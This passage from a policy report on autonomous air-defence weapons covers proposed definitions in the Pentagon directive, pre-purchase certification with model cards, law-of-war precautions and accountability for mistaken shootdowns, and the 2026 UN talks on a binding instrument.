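Two proposals for the updated directive concern its definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the term "autonomous weapon" include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. This could matter for a network that merges tracks from many radars and assigns targets to each battery, because reviewing each battery alone could miss an error in the shared software that sends the same wrong target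 to all of them.

### Certification before purchase

In an April 2026 paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that Congress require military AI systems to meet standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability before the Pentagon signs a contract. Suppliers would record the results on a standard "model card", along with representative training data, known failures and suitable uses. Unlike ARI's five-second rule, the certification proposal lists no exclusion for time-critical defensive systems.

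ARI argues that opacity and brittleness are design problems that operators cannot fix once a system is in use. It also warns that restrictions become harder to impose once a programme has gained political supporters and units have come to depend on it. Ding's cases support this reasoning. The two proposals could still conflict, because a certificate issued before a contract rests on evidence gathered before the software has been used with the real radar and crew in the real airspace. If officials treated that certificate as final, certification would repeat the waterfall problem.

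A useful card would therefore change with every software version and give trial counts instead of an overall robustness score. A hypothetical card might report no false alarms in 12,000 flights by transport aircraft with working IFF, and three in 400 flights by descending jets that gave no IFF reply. The first result limits the error rate to about 1 in 4,000. The second is consistent with a rate of almost 2%, so a commander should not use automatic fire near a route used by returning aircraft when IFF is unreliable.

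### Who answers for a wrong shot

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military targets. They must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify a target and cancelling an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out both duties. It defines attacks to include violence "in defence", so firing at an approaching aircraft counts as an attack. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the duty of distinction.

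Which precautions are feasible depends on the time available. A captain who has 5 minutes can make radio calls that would be impossible in 9 seconds. In automatic mode nobody verifies the target before launch, so commanders have to take most precautions earlier, by limiting the firing area, testing IFF, obtaining flight schedules or closing the airspace. Iran left its airspace open in January 2020 while its missile crews expected an attack, and by the time an operator saw Flight 752, it was too late to close the airspace, which would have been the best precaution.

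The duty of distinction protects civilians, not a country's own forces, so shooting down a friendly jet is mainly a matter for the armed service's own rules and courts. Whether civilians or friendly forces are at risk, the Department of Defense directive requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Horowitz argues that the commander who authorised the use of force remains accountable even when a machine selects the target.

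Commanders may be accountable in principle without facing any penalty. The American investigation of the Tornado shootdown found no negligence, nobody was punished for White's death, and the one letter of censure after Vincennes was withdrawn. Investigators criticised the captain of Gettysburg much more harshly. These outcomes may be consistent, because a crew that follows bad rules under pressure may have acted reasonably. In that case, the people who wrote the rules, accepted the test results or delayed a repair should also have to explain their decisions. Under Ding's argument, the contractors that build the software should do so as well.

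NSPM-11 does not clearly settle who is accountable for a mistaken launch. CSIS reads it as placing accountability at every level of command. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises it as tying commanders' personal accountability to duties about censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, which have little to do with such a launch.

Whatever the legal standard, better records would help investigators distinguish a reasonable decision based on a false report from a careless decision. A battery's log should show who approved its software version, who set the firing criteria, who switched it to automatic, and what that person knew about friendly traffic. A state can owe victims an explanation and compensation even when no individual has committed a crime.

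### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block a decision. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of countries and campaign groups want to regulate or ban autonomous weapons.

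The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed it. The United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

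The delegates instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, and will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Both views have some basis, since the experts now have to produce a text but any major power can still block a treaty when they finish.

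The outcome does not settle how the instrument would treat defensive systems. UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as those that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, which could include Patriot or Aegis in automatic mode. Campaigners are more concerned about autonomous weapons that target people than about air defence, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the decision chiefly for delaying a ban on those weapons.

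The Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The United States has consistently opposed that phrase, which Horowitz says implies more supervision than many existing weapons receive. The effect on air defence would depend largely on how the drafters define the phrase. If a person must approve every shot, the ship in the earlier example could fire only once during an attack by several 900 m/s missiles. Automatic defence could continue if commanders can exercise control beforehand by limiting the area, duration and type of target. The drafters would then have to decide how narrow those limits must be, and what a commander must know about civilian traffic before switching the system on.
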